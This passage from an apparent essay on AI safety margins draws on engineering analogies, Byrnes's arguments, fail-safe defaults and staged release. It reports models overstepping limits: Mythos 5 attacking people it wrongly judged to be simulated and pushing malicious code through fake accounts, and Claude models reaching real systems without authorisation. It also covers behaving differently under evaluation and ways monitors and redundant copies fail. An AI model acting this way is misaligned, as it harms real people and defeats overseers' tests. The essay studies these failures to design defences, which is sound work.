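Testers could estimate the bias by comparing a model's behavior on otherwise identical tasks with and without signs of a test. If the model acted harmfully in 1% of tasks with those signs and 3% of tasks without them, its margin would need an extra factor of 3. However, it is hard to ensure that the model can't distinguish the second group from ordinary use.

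Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This can't fully explain its behaviour, because it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated is dangerous in use.

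Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated. Better training would be a reason to loosen a limit, but the result is harder to trust if the models knew they were being tested.

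### Byrnes's case against borrowing from engineering

In 2021 Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised people worried about AI catastrophe for rejecting safety practices from other engineering fields. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He used to be a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

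His argument concerns AGI, by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company by itself. It has these premises:

1. High-reliability engineering starts from a specification. Engineers know exactly what a bridge or a sensor should do in every situation that matters. Nobody could write such a document for an AGI that runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of.
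2. Engineers know the environment, including its temperatures, loads and adversaries. AGIs would work in a world that might differ radically from today's, partly because of what they themselves did.
3. Engineers understand how the system works well enough to predict its performance from its parts. They then compare those predictions with large amounts of test data, which can expose things they left out. Nobody understands advanced AI this well.
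4. Some situations allow no second attempt. Engineers couldn't test the solar probe's sensor in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked the first time because they understood it. The first time AGIs have an opportunity to seize power irreversibly, their decisions also have to be acceptable.

Byrnes still regards engineering standards as the bare minimum for getting a new system right the first time, and he thinks AI researchers are nowhere near meeting them.

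The third premise seems the most important for calibration. Engineers can extrapolate from a test to new conditions if they understand why the system behaves as it does. The static calculation for Tacoma failed because the designers lacked that understanding, even though they had a specification and knew the site was windy.

### Three replies

Byrnes argues that even if AI improves gradually, developers can't rely on finding problems by trial and error while the stakes are low, because millions of fast, cooperating AGIs would still face conditions very different from any safe test. He compares this to testing whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere by setting off one a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful. If there is a threshold, a safe result at one size is weak evidence that the next size will be safe.

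The comparison is a little too strong, because a small test can also produce measurements that confirm or contradict a theory of where the threshold lies. But without a theory, gradual progress produces only a series of successes. Tacoma's deck showed warning signs for months, and nobody interpreted them in time.

A commenter on the post suggested making narrow components reliable, such as ensuring that a single response from a language model resists certain attacks 99.99% of the time. The commenter compared this to making cars safe, which helps with traffic problems but doesn't solve them all. Byrnes replied that it is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour and then driving it fast in cold rain, where it may be useless however reliable it was on the track.

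Even on the track, small failure rates add up. An agent that takes 10,000 independent steps, each with a 99.99% chance of success, has a 63% chance of at least one failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) also argues that reliable components aren't enough, because failures can arise from how the whole system behaves. The reply is still useful for an agent with a narrow job, because its conditions are much more like the track.

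The third reply is that developers can specify hazards even if they can't specify good behaviour. Another commenter pointed to the methods of Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, which start from outcomes that must not happen and the conditions that make them possible. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, its designers should prevent it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Khlaaf draws a similar distinction for driverless cars between system requirements, such as taking the correct lane for a turn, and safety requirements, such as not crossing a lane boundary when this would force other drivers to brake or swerve sharply.

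Byrnes had already considered a version of this, in which the AGI must not break the law. A clever system that follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes. If it reliably follows the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AGI follows either the letter or the spirit.

This answer is convincing for rules that the AI has to obey of its own accord, but less so for limits that other software enforces. A bank can refuse any payment above $500 from the account-managing agent, whatever the agent is trying to do. Khlaaf wants developers to define an "operational design domain", the specific conditions in which a system is supposed to work. An operating limit can enforce those conditions, which provides part of the known environment that Byrnes says is missing. But the system then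 can't do the open-ended work that makes AGI valuable, so this reply becomes weaker as developers grant more autonomy.

### Safeguards that need no probability

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, explain that standard risk analysis struggles with new technology because its estimate of total risk omits any event missing from its list of possible harms. They propose using strategies that don't require a complete list, drawn from a collection of more than 100 from other fields. In an earlier project on reducing false statements by an AI system, reviewers judged 15% of these strategies highly promising and new to the problem. This shows that the collection can be a source of ideas, but it doesn't show how much risk those ideas remove.

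A fail-safe default puts a system into a safe state when something unexpected happens, for instance by passing the decision to a person. It works best when the default is to refuse. An agent that can reach only five approved websites can't contact a stranger on a sixth, whether a malicious user told it to, it mistakenly believes it is in a simulation, or it has a reason nobody has thought of.

AISI took this approach after its incident, pausing its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designed the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These measures don't require an estimate of how often a model will misbehave, but the barriers must work and a safe state must be available. Stopping an agent halfway through a hospital's medication orders, for example, could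 itself cause harm.

Releasing a model in reversible stages limits the harm from faults the developer didn't anticipate. Suppose a fault harms 1 user in 10,000 each day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and withdraw the model. The fault would harm about 100,000 people if the model had 100 million users, but about 1,000 if the first stage were limited to 1 million. The Institute for Security and Technology wants control to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, and less on tests before release. But withdrawing a model can't undo a catastrophe, and a small stage can miss rare faults or weaknesses that misusers discover only after the model becomes popular.

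Wide fixed margins are cruder, and they have to apply to the right quantity, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge shows. More static strength would have done little for the bridge. The deeper trusses in the original plan might have saved it, although their designers weren't thinking about self-reinforcing oscillation.

For AI, a margin on access is therefore safer than an equally large margin on a test score. Cutting the number of users to a tenth reduces every harm that grows with use, including harms nobody has listed, while requiring a cyber score ten times lower protects only against harms that the score reflects. Having fewer users does little to prevent a failure that needs only one run, so restrictions on what the system can reach matter more there.

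None of these measures defines an acceptable level of risk, and a developer could spend heavily on the wrong ones. Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilistic methods to become more cost-effective as data accumulate. Until then, it makes sense to use calibrated margins for the errors developers can measure and these cruder safeguards for those they can't.

### Flaws shared by every copy

Redundancy also doesn't require an exact probability, but it works only if failures don't coincide. Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that a data centre full of AIs, 99.9% of them well behaved, could be managed like an institution made of imperfect people. Suppose five AIs vote on each decision and each is wrong once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million cases. If all five are copies of one model and the same situations mislead them all, the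 majority is wrong once in 1,000. If only a tenth of each AI's errors come from a shared cause, the majority is still wrong about once in 10,000, and adding copies hardly helps.

Independence is a poor assumption for software. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts often fail at random, while software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause which persists until someone changes the design or another relevant factor. Two beams have different flaws in their steel, but two copies of a model have identical weights. (Some randomness in their answers makes their errors less than perfectly correlated.)

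Failures can also share a cause in the system's surroundings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. The four cases are therefore closer to one observation than to four when estimating how often such barriers fail. A simple check of the connection before each run might have caught the fault, whereas a fifth layer of AI monitoring would not have repaired it.

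Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, though perhaps less than one would hope. Järviniemi and colleagues found behaviour similar to Mythos 5's in models from other providers. Checks that don't use a language model, such as a payment cap or a physical disconnection from the internet, probably share fewer weaknesses with the system they protect.

One advantage of identical copies is that a developer that hosts its model can correct or withdraw them all at once, whereas the owner of 1,000 faulty beams has to repair them one by one.
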